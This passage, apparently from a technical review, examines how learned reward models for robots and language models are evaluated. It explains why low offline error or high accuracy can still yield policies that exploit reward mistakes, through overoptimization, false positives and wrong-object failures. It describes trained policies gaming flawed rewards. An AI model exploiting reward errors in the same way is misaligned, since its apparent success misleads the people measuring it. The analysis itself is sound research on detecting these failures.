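In another test, RynnValue removed low-quality segments from the recordings before a single policy learned all four tasks by imitation. Average success rose from 35% to 42.5%, but success on the drawer task fell from 40% to 0%. The researchers suspect that the outside camera didn't show the grasp or the alignment of the box clearly enough, so the filter removed useful segments. A policy trained with IQL and the same reward model had succeeded at that task 90% of the time. IQL can give a misjudged action less weight and still learn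 from it, whereas filtering removes the action. IQL also had the human success label.

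## Why can a reward with small errors on stored data train a bad policy?

An offline error is an average over stored recordings, so each behaviour counts in proportion to how often it appears in them. Training moves the policy towards whichever behaviour gets the highest reward, even if that behaviour almost never appears in the recordings. A reward model can therefore have a tiny average error and still train a policy that always fails, if its one large mistake is to give the highest reward to a rare behaviour that fails.

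### Three behaviours and one mistake

Suppose a robot that has to open a drawer can do only three things.

| Behaviour | Share of stored data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Stands still | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Pulls beside the handle | 1% | 0 | 1.5 |

The learned reward is exactly right on 99% of the data and off by 1.5 on the other 1%, so its mean absolute error is 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015. But the best policy under this reward always pulls beside the handle and never opens the drawer.

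Other offline scores don't reveal the problem either. On the same data, the AUROC is 0.98 and the Pearson correlation with the true reward is 0.96. If a reward of 1 or more counts as success, precision is 0.98 and recall is 1. A random test set of 100 recordings has a 37% chance of containing no pull beside the handle, in which case the measured error is zero.

The example also works when rewards can't exceed 1, as is the case for many vision-language rewards. Learned rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1 would lead to the same policy, with an average error of 0.06.

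The harm from the mistake depends on how strongly the robot exploits the reward. A simple way to vary this is best-of-n sampling, which takes n attempts at random and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The chosen attempt succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ, the chance that at least one attempt opens the drawer and none pulls beside the handle.

| Attempts to choose from (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
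|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen attempt succeeds | 50% | 74% | 90% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

Choosing among eight attempts works very well, but choosing among 256 works very badly, even though the reward model and its offline scores are the same in both cases. Researchers call it overoptimization when true reward first rises with predicted reward and then falls.

### When a small error is enough

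Regret measures what a policy loses because it learned from the wrong reward. If J(π) is the total true reward that policy π earns on average, and π* is the policy with the highest total, then

regret = J(π*) − J(π)

Dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst possible policies puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy that pulls beside the handle has a regret of 1.

Luo and colleagues summarise *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, as showing that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimization. For a policy that makes a single choice among a few behaviours, some algebra shows why this is so and when low error is enough.

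Let eᵢ be the reward model's error on behaviour i, dᵢ that behaviour's share of the stored data, and ε = Σ dᵢ|eᵢ| the average error. If behaviour a is truly the best but the policy picks b, which has the highest learned reward, then

regret ≤ |eₐ| + |e_b| ≤ ε / min(dₐ, d_b)

The first inequality holds because the learned reward rates b at least as high as a, so errors on those two behaviours must account for any true advantage a has over b. The second holds because those errors, weighted by each behaviour's share of the data, add up to at most ε.

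For the drawer, the limit is 0.015/0.01 = 1.5. Regret can't exceed 1, so an average error of 0.015 doesn't rule out any level of regret. An average error below 0.01 would have guaranteed that the policy opens the drawer. So if the data include every behaviour the policy can choose, a small enough error guarantees low regret. How small depends on the rarest behaviour that matters, so no single threshold is safe for every dataset. If a behaviour is missing from the data, even an error of zero doesn't guarantee that the reward scores that behaviour correctly.

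Unlike a limit on the average error, a limit on the largest error doesn't depend on the data's mix of behaviours. If the reward is never wrong by more than δ on any step the robot can reach, the regret over a long task is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. But small errors add up over many steps. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit on regret is 2, which is too loose to be useful on a task where the reward for success is 1.

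This also helps explain why pessimistic offline reinforcement learning can tolerate a bad reward, since the policy seldom reaches the rare behaviours where a large error could go unnoticed.

### Large errors that do no harm

A reward with large errors can also train a good policy. If we multiply the true drawer reward by 10 and add 5, the three behaviours get 15, 5 and 5. The average error is 9.5, more than 600 times that of the reward that produced the bad policy, but the policy that maximizes this reward still opens the drawer every time.

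Adding terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), as in *RynnValue*'s robot training, is called potential shaping. It is harmless because nearly all of the added terms cancel over a whole attempt:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that the first term on the right approaches zero as the attempt goes on, and the second depends only on where the robot starts. The policy can't change either term, so shaping doesn't affect which policy is best.

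For a short task without discounting, let Φ be 10 when the hand is at the drawer handle and 0 at the start and end of the attempt. A robot that reaches the handle and then opens the drawer has true rewards of 0 and 1. With shaping, it gets 10 and −9, which also add up to 1. If it reaches the handle but fails to open the drawer, it gets 10 and −10, which add up to the correct total of 0. The reward at each step is off by 10, but both totals are correct.

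By contrast, adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if all attempts last equally long or never end. Otherwise, a positive constant favours longer attempts, as it would have in CartPole with the usual ending rule, and a negative constant favours shorter ones.

### Distances that ignore harmless changes

EPIC, the distance that Rocamonde and colleagues computed for CLIP, comes from Gleave and colleagues. To cancel out shaping, it first puts each reward into a standard form:

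C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action, capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. If shaping raises Φ(s), the first term falls and the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the change cancels. A change in Φ(s′) also cancels, and the last term removes any constant shift. The Pearson correlation between the two standard forms then does not depend on their scale.

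Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance D limits regret:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. The important condition is in K. For every step that the best policy under either reward takes, K times that step's frequency in the test data must be at least its frequency under the policy. In the drawer example, the policy pulls beside the handle every time, but only 1% of the data shows this, so K is at least 100. The EPIC distance there is about 0.15, and the limit on regret comes out above 100 even with γ set to zero. To rule out complete failure, the distance would have to be below 0.001.

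Test data with better coverage would reveal the mistake. If each of the three behaviours made up a third of the data, the correlation between the learned and true rewards would fall from 0.96 to 0.19, and the EPIC distance would rise to 0.64, close to the 0.71 for unrelated rewards. Gleave and colleagues recommend data that broadly covers plausible situations, and in their experiments they use sources such as rollouts of random actions. Such rollouts may not be broad enough for a robot arm, because random movements rarely produce the near-misses that a trained policy can reach.

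EPIC's standard form draws the states S and S′ independently, so it needs rewards for transitions that could never happen, such as a hand at the drawer in one frame and across the table in the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that these transitions fall outside a learned reward model's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, avoid impossible transitions by using the environment's own physics. One of their standard forms is

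c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is now a state that action a can really lead to from s, and V(s) is the future reward that a fixed reference policy would collect from s. They then divide each reward by its size and measure the distance between the results. A STARC distance is zero only if the two rewards put all possible policies in the same order.

If the distance is small, switching from any policy to one that the learned reward scores higher is guaranteed to lower the true reward by at most a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some such switch must lower it by a large share. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no such guarantee. Their proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and the distance applies to one environment's physics. The distance also has to cover the whole reward function, and computing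 it requires the true reward. A score from a fixed set of recordings doesn't meet these conditions.

The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance in 49,152 comparisons between rewards in small random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. This is a useful improvement, but the distance is harder to estimate in a continuous environment. On a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, when it should have been zero. Their estimate for a reward with its sign reversed was 1.71. They argue that noise inflates the estimates without changing the ranking, and the five rewards they tested did come out in the expected order. A team could use such estimates to compare rewards in a simulator, but not to certify that a reward is safe.

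### Accuracy and results in language models

Researchers have compared many more reward models for language models than for robots. A reward model for a language model assigns a reward to a written reply to a prompt. The usual offline measure is accuracy, the share of test cases in which the better reply gets the higher reward. Developers use the rewards either to pick the best of n replies, which leaves the language model unchanged, or to train the language model, often with PPO.

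*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on choosing one correct reply out of four. Each model then picked the best of 16 replies on seven standard language-model tests. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and the average score on these tests was 0.87.

PPO results were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark accuracy tended to give poor results. But those with accuracies from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with about the same score, close to the 60.3 of a model trained on the same preference data by another method. This pattern held only when the reward model and the policy came from the same model family and used similar training prompts. Otherwise, results fell sharply, and some of the benchmark's top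 scorers brought no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, controlled the differences between models more tightly. They trained ten reward models from the same base, each on data with a different share of the preference labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the true reward for the other nine, making 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

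(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

where π₀ is the starting policy, π the policy optimized for the imperfect reward, and π* the one optimized for the true reward. The three-behaviour robot would score −1, because it starts at 50% success and drops to 0 when it could have reached 100%.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent pairs would. Wen and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so PPO could exploit errors more freely than it could in most real training.

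If a reward model's mistakes were pure noise, accuracy would be a better guide. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing replies for their high learned reward then also selects lucky noise, and the share of the predicted gain that is real is

σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²)

where σᵣ is the spread of the true reward and σ the spread of the noise. If the two are equal, pairwise accuracy is 75% and half of the predicted gain is real. More selection still brings more true reward under this model, just less than predicted. But Wen and colleagues found pairs in which true reward fell as selection grew stronger. Independent noise can't explain that, whereas a systematic mistake on a few high-scoring replies can.

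Their tests with different replies support this. Accuracy best predicted PPO results when the test compared very good replies with middling ones, and best-of-n results when it compared middling replies with poor ones. PPO changes the policy more, so errors on very good replies matter more.

Testing on the policy's own replies should help for the same reason. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead when the test replies differ from those the policy produces. Wen and colleagues' results support this only weakly. When they took the test replies from the model they were about to train, the rank correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64.

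### Better tests and weaker correlations

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of test replies made a much larger difference. They compared 14 reward models on mathematics, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They used each model to pick the best of up to 1,024 answers, and measured overoptimization as the area between the curves of predicted and true reward, divided by the area under the true curve. Models with less overoptimization trained better policies with PPO (r² above 0.7), but measuring overoptimization took more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model.

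They then looked for a test that takes little compute and would predict overoptimization. The table shows r², the share of the variation that each test accounts for, with two policies.

| Correct answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | r², MetaMath policy | r², Llama 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an early GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
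| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The test in the top row, which follows the original RewardBench, is almost useless because a reward model could tell human-written solutions from machine-written ones by length, without checking the mathematics. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and the machine-written ones averaged 407.

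The designs that best predicted overoptimization weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One with an r² near 0.9 for overoptimization had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while the best design for PPO reached more than 0.83 (a correlation of about 0.91). Kim and colleagues compared all 16 designs on the same 14 models, so the best design's r² is probably somewhat too high. The comparison still shows that a test can fail because of its recordings or replies, even if accuracy is a reasonable thing to measure.

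Other studies report weaker links. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, the best rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-n and 0.37 with PPO. All the published rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if calculated from six reward models. Six is too few to tell a weak link from none. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to ranking errors expected to do more harm in training. This usually raised the correlation with the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

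*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several offline scores with human ratings of the trained language models. Accuracy predicted the ratings better than the other scores. Spearman and Kendall correlations, which here measured how well a reward model ranks whole language models, were almost unrelated to the ratings. A reward model's scores in its weaker areas also predicted the ratings better than its average score did, perhaps because training can exploit any area where the reward is unreliable.

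Model size can create a misleading correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods in which the language model also serves as the reward model. For one method, more accurate models seemed to perform slightly better, but this was because larger models were better at both. The link disappeared among models of the same size. Model size could also explain a correlation in the robot experiments that compare CLIP models of different sizes.

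### From written replies to robot attempts

The argument about rare behaviours also applies to robots, since it doesn't depend on what the reward model scores. The problem may be worse for robot policies, because a small change in early actions can lead to states that no recording contains.

Kim and colleagues' warning about shortcuts probably applies here too. A reward model could score well on RoboRewardBench's shortened videos by using where they stop, much as a language reward model can use the length of an answer. Failures from several policies would be the closest equivalent of wrong answers from several language models, and several attempts at the same task would be the equivalent of several answers to the same question.

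The correlations found for language reward models don't transfer to robot rewards. A language reward model usually gives one score to a complete reply, while many robot rewards also have to guide the robot through the steps before success. According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also found that training depends on how much the reward varies across the policy's own outputs, which accuracy doesn't measure. The same problem occurs in robots, where flat, noisy rewards stopped many of SOLE-R1's policies from learning.

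Best-of-n, where the language-model evidence is strongest, is also less useful for a robot. A robot can't undo 15 of its 16 attempts at opening a real drawer the way a language model can discard 15 of 16 replies. It would need a simulator or predicted videos to choose an attempt before acting, as in the *RynnValue* test with four proposed action sequences. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore a poor guide to how a robot reward would perform in reinforcement learning.

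Malik and colleagues' finding about model families has no direct equivalent in robotics either, because a robot's policy and its reward model often have little in common. The nearest parallel is a mismatch in tasks, cameras or simulators. Such a mismatch could explain RoboReward 8B's weak result in ManiSkill3, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

Wen and colleagues had to treat one reward model's scores as the true reward when judging another, because nobody can write down the true reward for a reply. A simulator can check whether a drawer is open, so a robot version of their experiment could measure regret directly.

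## Which reward errors do the most damage in training?

False positives usually do the most damage, because they teach the policy to repeat wrong behaviour. False negatives mostly slow learning, though they can stop it if the policy rarely succeeds or the reward model misses nearly every success. A reward can also be too flat or noisy to guide a policy, and precision, recall, F1 and accuracy don't measure either problem.

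### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose a robot tries to open a drawer 100 times. It succeeds 10 times, pulls beside the handle 5 times, and does nothing useful the other 85 times. Reward model A rewards 5 of the 10 successes, chosen at random, and no failures. Reward model B rewards all 10 successes and all 5 pulls beside the handle. Each makes five mistakes, so both are 95% accurate.

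Under A, opening the drawer is rewarded only half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average, and everything else earns 0. Under B, pulling beside the handle earns as much as opening the drawer, so the reward doesn't favour success. If pulling beside the handle is also quicker, training will favour it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.82 after 20 steps of pulling beside the handle, but 0.67 after 40 steps of opening the drawer.

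Suppose the model rewards a success with probability a and a particular kind of failure with probability b. If both take equally long, a policy earns more predicted reward by succeeding only when a > b. False negatives lower a, but as long as a stays above b for every kind of failure the policy can reach, they only slow learning. False positives raise b, which may be high for one kind of failure even when the average false-positive rate is low, because a model that rewards 1% of all failures may reward that kind every time.

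### Flipping rewards at random

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared false-positive and false-negative rewards on a task where a robot arm had to move its hand close to a target. In one condition, they flipped negative rewards to positive at a chosen rate, and in the other they flipped positive rewards to negative. The arm still learned with a very large false-negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

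They argue that a false positive encourages the arm to return to the wrong place. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because random flips in the reward don't favour any particular place. If rewards are 0 or 1, with a false-positive rate of p and a false-negative rate of q, the average reward is 1 − q at the target and p everywhere else. The target still has the highest average reward as long as p + q is below 1.

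The number of wrong rewards is a more likely cause. If the hand is at its target in 1% of the training examples, a false-positive rate of 10% creates about ten false rewards for every true one, while a false-negative rate of 10% removes only one true reward in ten. A vision-language model's mistakes are probably more harmful than randomly flipped rewards, because they tend to recur on similar images.

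Lin and colleagues then designed a reward with no false positives. It is positive only if the camera image exactly matches an image of the goal, which almost never happens. To supply positive rewards, they relabelled about 45% of the training examples as if the image the robot reached had been its goal. Robots trained this way did about as well as robots trained on the true state. The researchers also discarded examples that looked like false negatives, because these still slow learning. A training method without another source of positive rewards can't tolerate nearly as many false negatives.

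### False positives in games with rare rewards

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that follow written instructions in Crafter (a two-dimensional version of Minecraft), Montezuma's Revenge (a hard Atari adventure) and a Minigrid navigation task. The agents received the game's own reward for reaching a goal, plus a vision-language reward for how closely their behaviour matched the current instruction. They often did worse than agents that received a bonus for exploring new situations instead of the vision-language reward.

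Huang and colleagues compared a simulated reward model that makes false positives with one that makes false negatives. False positives lowered the final training score more. But false negatives are less harmful in this setting because the game has its own reward for reaching the goal, so an agent that misses the extra reward can still learn. Many robot policies have no other reward to learn from.

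Their theory has a similar limit. They treat the vision-language reward as an estimate h(s) of the future reward available from situation s, and call the estimate pessimistic if

maxₐ [r(s, a) + γE h(s′)] ≥ h(s)

where r is the game's own reward and s′ the next situation. A single overestimate can break this condition and raise the upper limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one. Underestimates leave that limit in place. But an estimate of zero everywhere also meets the condition, and it gives the agent no help at all. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn quickly despite false negatives.

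The researchers trace many false positives to cosine similarity, the measure that CLIP-style rewards use to compare behaviour with text. They reversed recordings, put "do not" in front of instructions, swapped the order of two subtasks, and cut one of the two. The recordings no longer matched the instructions, but the models still gave them high scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents exploited this by repeating easy actions, such as moving in one direction, instead of learning harder ones that need good timing.

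The proposed remedy, BIMI, gives a yes-or-no reward instead of a graded similarity score, and adds a term based on mutual information to stop the agent from overfitting to noisy rewards. BIMI made learning significantly more efficient. However, Huang and colleagues count any reward for an unfulfilled instruction as a false positive, including deserved partial credit. A yes-or-no reward could therefore remove useful guidance along with the errors.

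### Tuning the instruction on a few demonstrations

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Qwen3-VL 8B gave the nut-assembly policy a yes-or-no reward at every step. The task was to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, but the model often rewarded the robot while it was still picking up the nut. The policy earned more and more predicted reward but never finished the task.

The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the model alone. It takes three to ten demonstrations and cuts each one off after every step, which gives many short clips with known labels. A second vision-language model then rewrites the instruction up to 100 times. The search keeps a new version only if it raises

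(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes rewarded)

Lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point counts as much in the score as raising recall by 100 points. An instruction that never leads to a reward would therefore score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a better one. For this reason, the researchers ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

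The table shows the effect of tuning on four simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, reports it because an uneven mix of successes and failures can't inflate it.

| Task | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
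| Can into container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% | 87% → 84% |
| Square nut onto peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% | 66% → 53% |
| Nut onto peg (the failed policy's task) | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% | 48% → 57% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% | 50% → 71% |

With the original instruction, the model rewarded failures about nine times as often as successes on the failed policy's task. The paper attributes the policy's failure to the false positives, but the false negatives also matter, because the policy would have received almost no reward even if it had discovered how to place the nut on the peg.

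The researchers then trained policies with one reward at the end of each attempt. The tuned instructions produced better policies on the can and square-nut tasks and raised success rates by up to 40% on four Meta-World tasks, where even policies trained with the true reward reached only about 60 to 80%. On a real Franka arm putting a lid on a pot, policies trained with the tuned instruction did about as well as those trained with the true reward. After around 100 attempts, their success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction, averaged over three training runs.

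The square nut task is the most informative case. Tuning the instruction removed the false positives, which had occurred at a rate of only 1.4%, but also removed four-fifths of the correct rewards, yet the policy improved. Balanced accuracy fell on both this task and the can task, so a team using that score to choose an instruction would have picked the worse one both times.

These figures call for caution because they come from the same clips that the search used, and all the failures are expert demonstrations cut short. A false-positive rate of zero on those clips doesn't show how the model would score a near miss by the policy. There may also be as few as 15 successful clips, since 33.3% and 6.7% match 5 and 1 out of 15.

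The low recall may also have mattered less in training than it appears to. The tuned instruction for the square nut requires the gripper to have let go of the nut. A clip that stops at the moment of success may not show the release, whereas a complete attempt may give the robot time to do it. Training also started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations, so it didn't depend on the reward model for its first examples of success.

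### Accepting only confident answers

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduced false positives by raising the threshold for success. The experiments used a real robot arm on five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. A world model generated 500 imagined attempts per task, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B picked out the successes. The policy then learned to imitate those successes, along with successful real attempts.

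The researchers labelled 40 attempts by hand and compared the labels with the model's answers to a direct yes-or-no question.

| Human label | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The model's precision was 0.65 and its recall 0.68. At those rates, 500 imagined attempts by the starting policy, which succeeded 46% of the time, would produce about 157 correctly accepted successes and 120 wrongly accepted failures. More than two-fifths of the attempts the policy imitated would be failures.

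Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report significantly fewer false positives on the same 40 attempts. Any attempt that passes this stricter rule would also have received a "yes" to the direct question, so the rule can't have recovered any of the 7 missed successes and may have missed others.

Missing a success does little harm here because the world model can generate another, but a wrongly accepted failure goes into the training data. Losing successes can still hurt the policy, which did worse on the drawing task when the researchers halved the number of imagined attempts to 250.

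After two rounds of training, the average success rate was 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only successful real attempts. This supports the method as a whole. The study didn't train a policy on attempts selected by the direct question, so it doesn't show how much the threshold contributed.

### Rewards too flat or misplaced to follow

A graded reward may fail to guide a policy even if it has no obvious false positives or false negatives. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plotted CLIP's reward along an expert's attempt to press a button in Meta-World. The reward reflected some aspects of the task but didn't consistently rise as the robot got closer to finishing. If the reward stays level or falls during a useful step, the policy gets no credit for that step.

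They then compared the path of an expert's gripper with the path of a policy trained on CLIP's reward. To close a window, the expert moved to the handle, touched it and pushed. The trained policy moved close to the window but never touched the handle. On the door task, it moved the gripper to where it should be after opening the door and stayed there, without opening the door. This suggests that CLIP's reward depended more on the arm's position than on whether the door was open.

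The policy never opened the door during training, so a true reward for success would have stayed at zero. The paper is inconsistent about whether training also included such a reward.

Noise makes a flat reward even harder to learn from. Suppose that touching the handle raises an attempt's reward by Δ on average, and that rewards for similar attempts have a standard deviation of σ. For the difference to reach two standard errors, the robot needs about

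n = 8σ²/Δ²

attempts of each kind. If σ is 0.1, that is 2 attempts when Δ is 0.2, but 200 when Δ is 0.02. The average rewards are in the right order in both cases. Many of SOLE-R1's policies failed because of weak signals like this.

Fu and colleagues tackle the problem by training two small networks on top of CLIP with the penalty

max(0, r(failure) − r(success) + δ)

The penalty is zero only if an image from a successful attempt scores at least δ higher than an image from a failed one, so the reward has to leave a gap between the two as well as rank them correctly. A similar penalty encourages later frames of a successful attempt to score higher than earlier ones. This training needs some successful attempts, so a second policy, trained only on the true reward, takes turns controlling the robot until it has collected some.

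### When false negatives are the main obstacle

In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, false negatives almost kept training from starting. The study used a small video classifier, not a vision-language model, and originally counted an attempt as a success only if the classifier gave it a success probability of at least 0.9. The researchers had checked that threshold only on the ten demonstrations used to train the classifier, and almost none of the policy's own attempts reached it.

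The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5 for reinforcement learning, but training with this classifier made the policies worse on average. The strict threshold gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, and the looser one probably counted too many failures as successes. If a model doesn't separate successes from failures well, no threshold will fix both problems.

The stick-pulling task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* is a clearer case because the model, given the original instruction, rewarded none of the clips. It made no false positives, but a policy trained on its rewards would have learned nothing. Tuning could help only by getting the model to reward more of the successful clips.

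Low recall matters more when the policy rarely succeeds. If the policy succeeds in a share s of attempts and the model's recall is R, the first correct reward takes 1/(sR) attempts on average. At the 6.7% recall found on the square nut after tuning, that is about 30 attempts for a policy that succeeds half the time and about 750 for one that succeeds 2% of the time. Several of the real-robot experiments used only around 60 to 100 attempts.

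A stricter threshold or instruction reduces false rewards but also loses some correct ones. The next table shows how many of each the square-nut model would give in 1,000 attempts if its rates on the clips also applied in training.

| Policy's true success rate | Original instruction: correct / false | Tuned instruction: correct / false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 / 14 | 1 / 0 |
| 50% | 167 / 7 | 34 / 0 |

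At 2% success, neither instruction works well. The original instruction gives twice as many false rewards as correct ones, and the tuned instruction gives almost no rewards. At 50% success, the original instruction's false rewards look minor, but they could become more common if they all came from one failure that the policy learned to repeat.

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes choosing the threshold using held-out successful recordings. The researchers would decide what share of real successes the model must accept, then use the highest threshold that still accepts that share. They would then measure false positives on separate failures and near misses. This prevents a threshold so strict that the policy never gets a reward, and shows how many false positives come with the required recall.

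### Matching the score to the damage

Precision best reflects the risk that a policy will learn the wrong behaviour. Tuning improved the policy on the square-nut task. If one in ten of the clips were successes, tuning would also have raised precision from 0.73 to 1, but lowered F1 from 0.46 to 0.13 and accuracy from 92% to 91%. This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one task with few clips, but it shows that F1 can fall after a change that helps training.

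Precision is useful for predicting how well a policy will train only if it reflects the policy's success rate at the start of training. Reporting the false-positive rate separately for each kind of failure, such as near misses and attempts on the wrong object, also helps.

Recall best reflects the risk of slow or stalled learning. On the stick-pulling task, the original instruction produced no rewards, so precision was undefined (0 divided by 0), but a recall of zero revealed the problem.

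F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it suits a team only if false positives and false negatives are about equally harmful in its training setup. Plain accuracy is the least informative of the four scores here, because models A and B both score 95% although only A reliably trains the policy to open the drawer.

All four scores depend only on whether each reward is above or below a threshold. Like AUROC, they can therefore fail to detect that a graded reward is too flat for a policy to follow. A better check is to take the average difference in reward between early and late stages of the same task, including in failed attempts, and divide it by the spread of rewards within each stage.

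## Can accuracy and task success both look good while the policy learns the wrong thing?

Yes. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a model with a good AUROC, meaning it separated successes from failures well. After training, the robot's success rate rose because it opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often, which neither AUROC nor success rate revealed.

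Opening the wrong drawer is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction didn't name.

### High scores for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues had already found that RoboReward 4B rewards this kind of failure. In the single-stage task of their real-robot experiment, the robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot handled some other object. During training, it signalled success correctly 6 times and wrongly 45 times, a precision of 0.12. Each signal also ended the attempt, so a false one stopped the robot before it could move the bowl.

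The policy improved from 20% to 55% success even though almost nine in ten of its success signals were wrong. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that the rewards are correct.

Robometer seemed to solve the problem. On the same task, it gave 18 correct success signals and no false ones. Its training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction and labeled with zero progress. In a separate offline test, Liang and colleagues gave it one instruction and two videos of different tasks, and it picked the matching video 97.6% of the time.

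*TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives another example of RoboReward's error. The instruction was to put an onion in a pot, but the robot left the onion on the table and moved an egg to the pot. The correct score was 1, but RoboReward 4B gave 4 and RoboReward 8B gave 5. Two Qwen3-VL models without reward training also gave 5, so the error probably comes from the underlying vision-language model. *TrustRoboReward* uses this example to show where its own reward model does better, so the example can't show how common the error is.

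### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether training on a learned reward makes wrong-object failures more common. In their simulated scene, the upper drawer starts partly open. They count a wrong-object failure when the robot fails to open the middle drawer by the required 54 mm but pulls the upper one more than 20 mm further out.

They started with a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. They then fine-tuned it with PPO, using 5,040 practice attempts per training run. After each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames, and this estimate was the reward. In the control runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

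The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs per reward.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from −2.0 to 5.2, so training on the completion signal had no clear effect on wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues later added three more runs with Robometer and three with the completion signal. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the eight completion-signal runs. Since the task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

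RoboReward 8B caused the same problem, although its developers had found a strong correlation between reward accuracy and policy success.

The published recipe for Robometer subtracts 1 point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues checked this threshold on 4,464 other drawer attempts. It would have ended 89% of the wrong-object failures, after an average of 236 steps, but only 73% of the successes, after an average of 295. Because shorter attempts lose fewer points, the recipe can reward opening the wrong drawer more than opening the right one.

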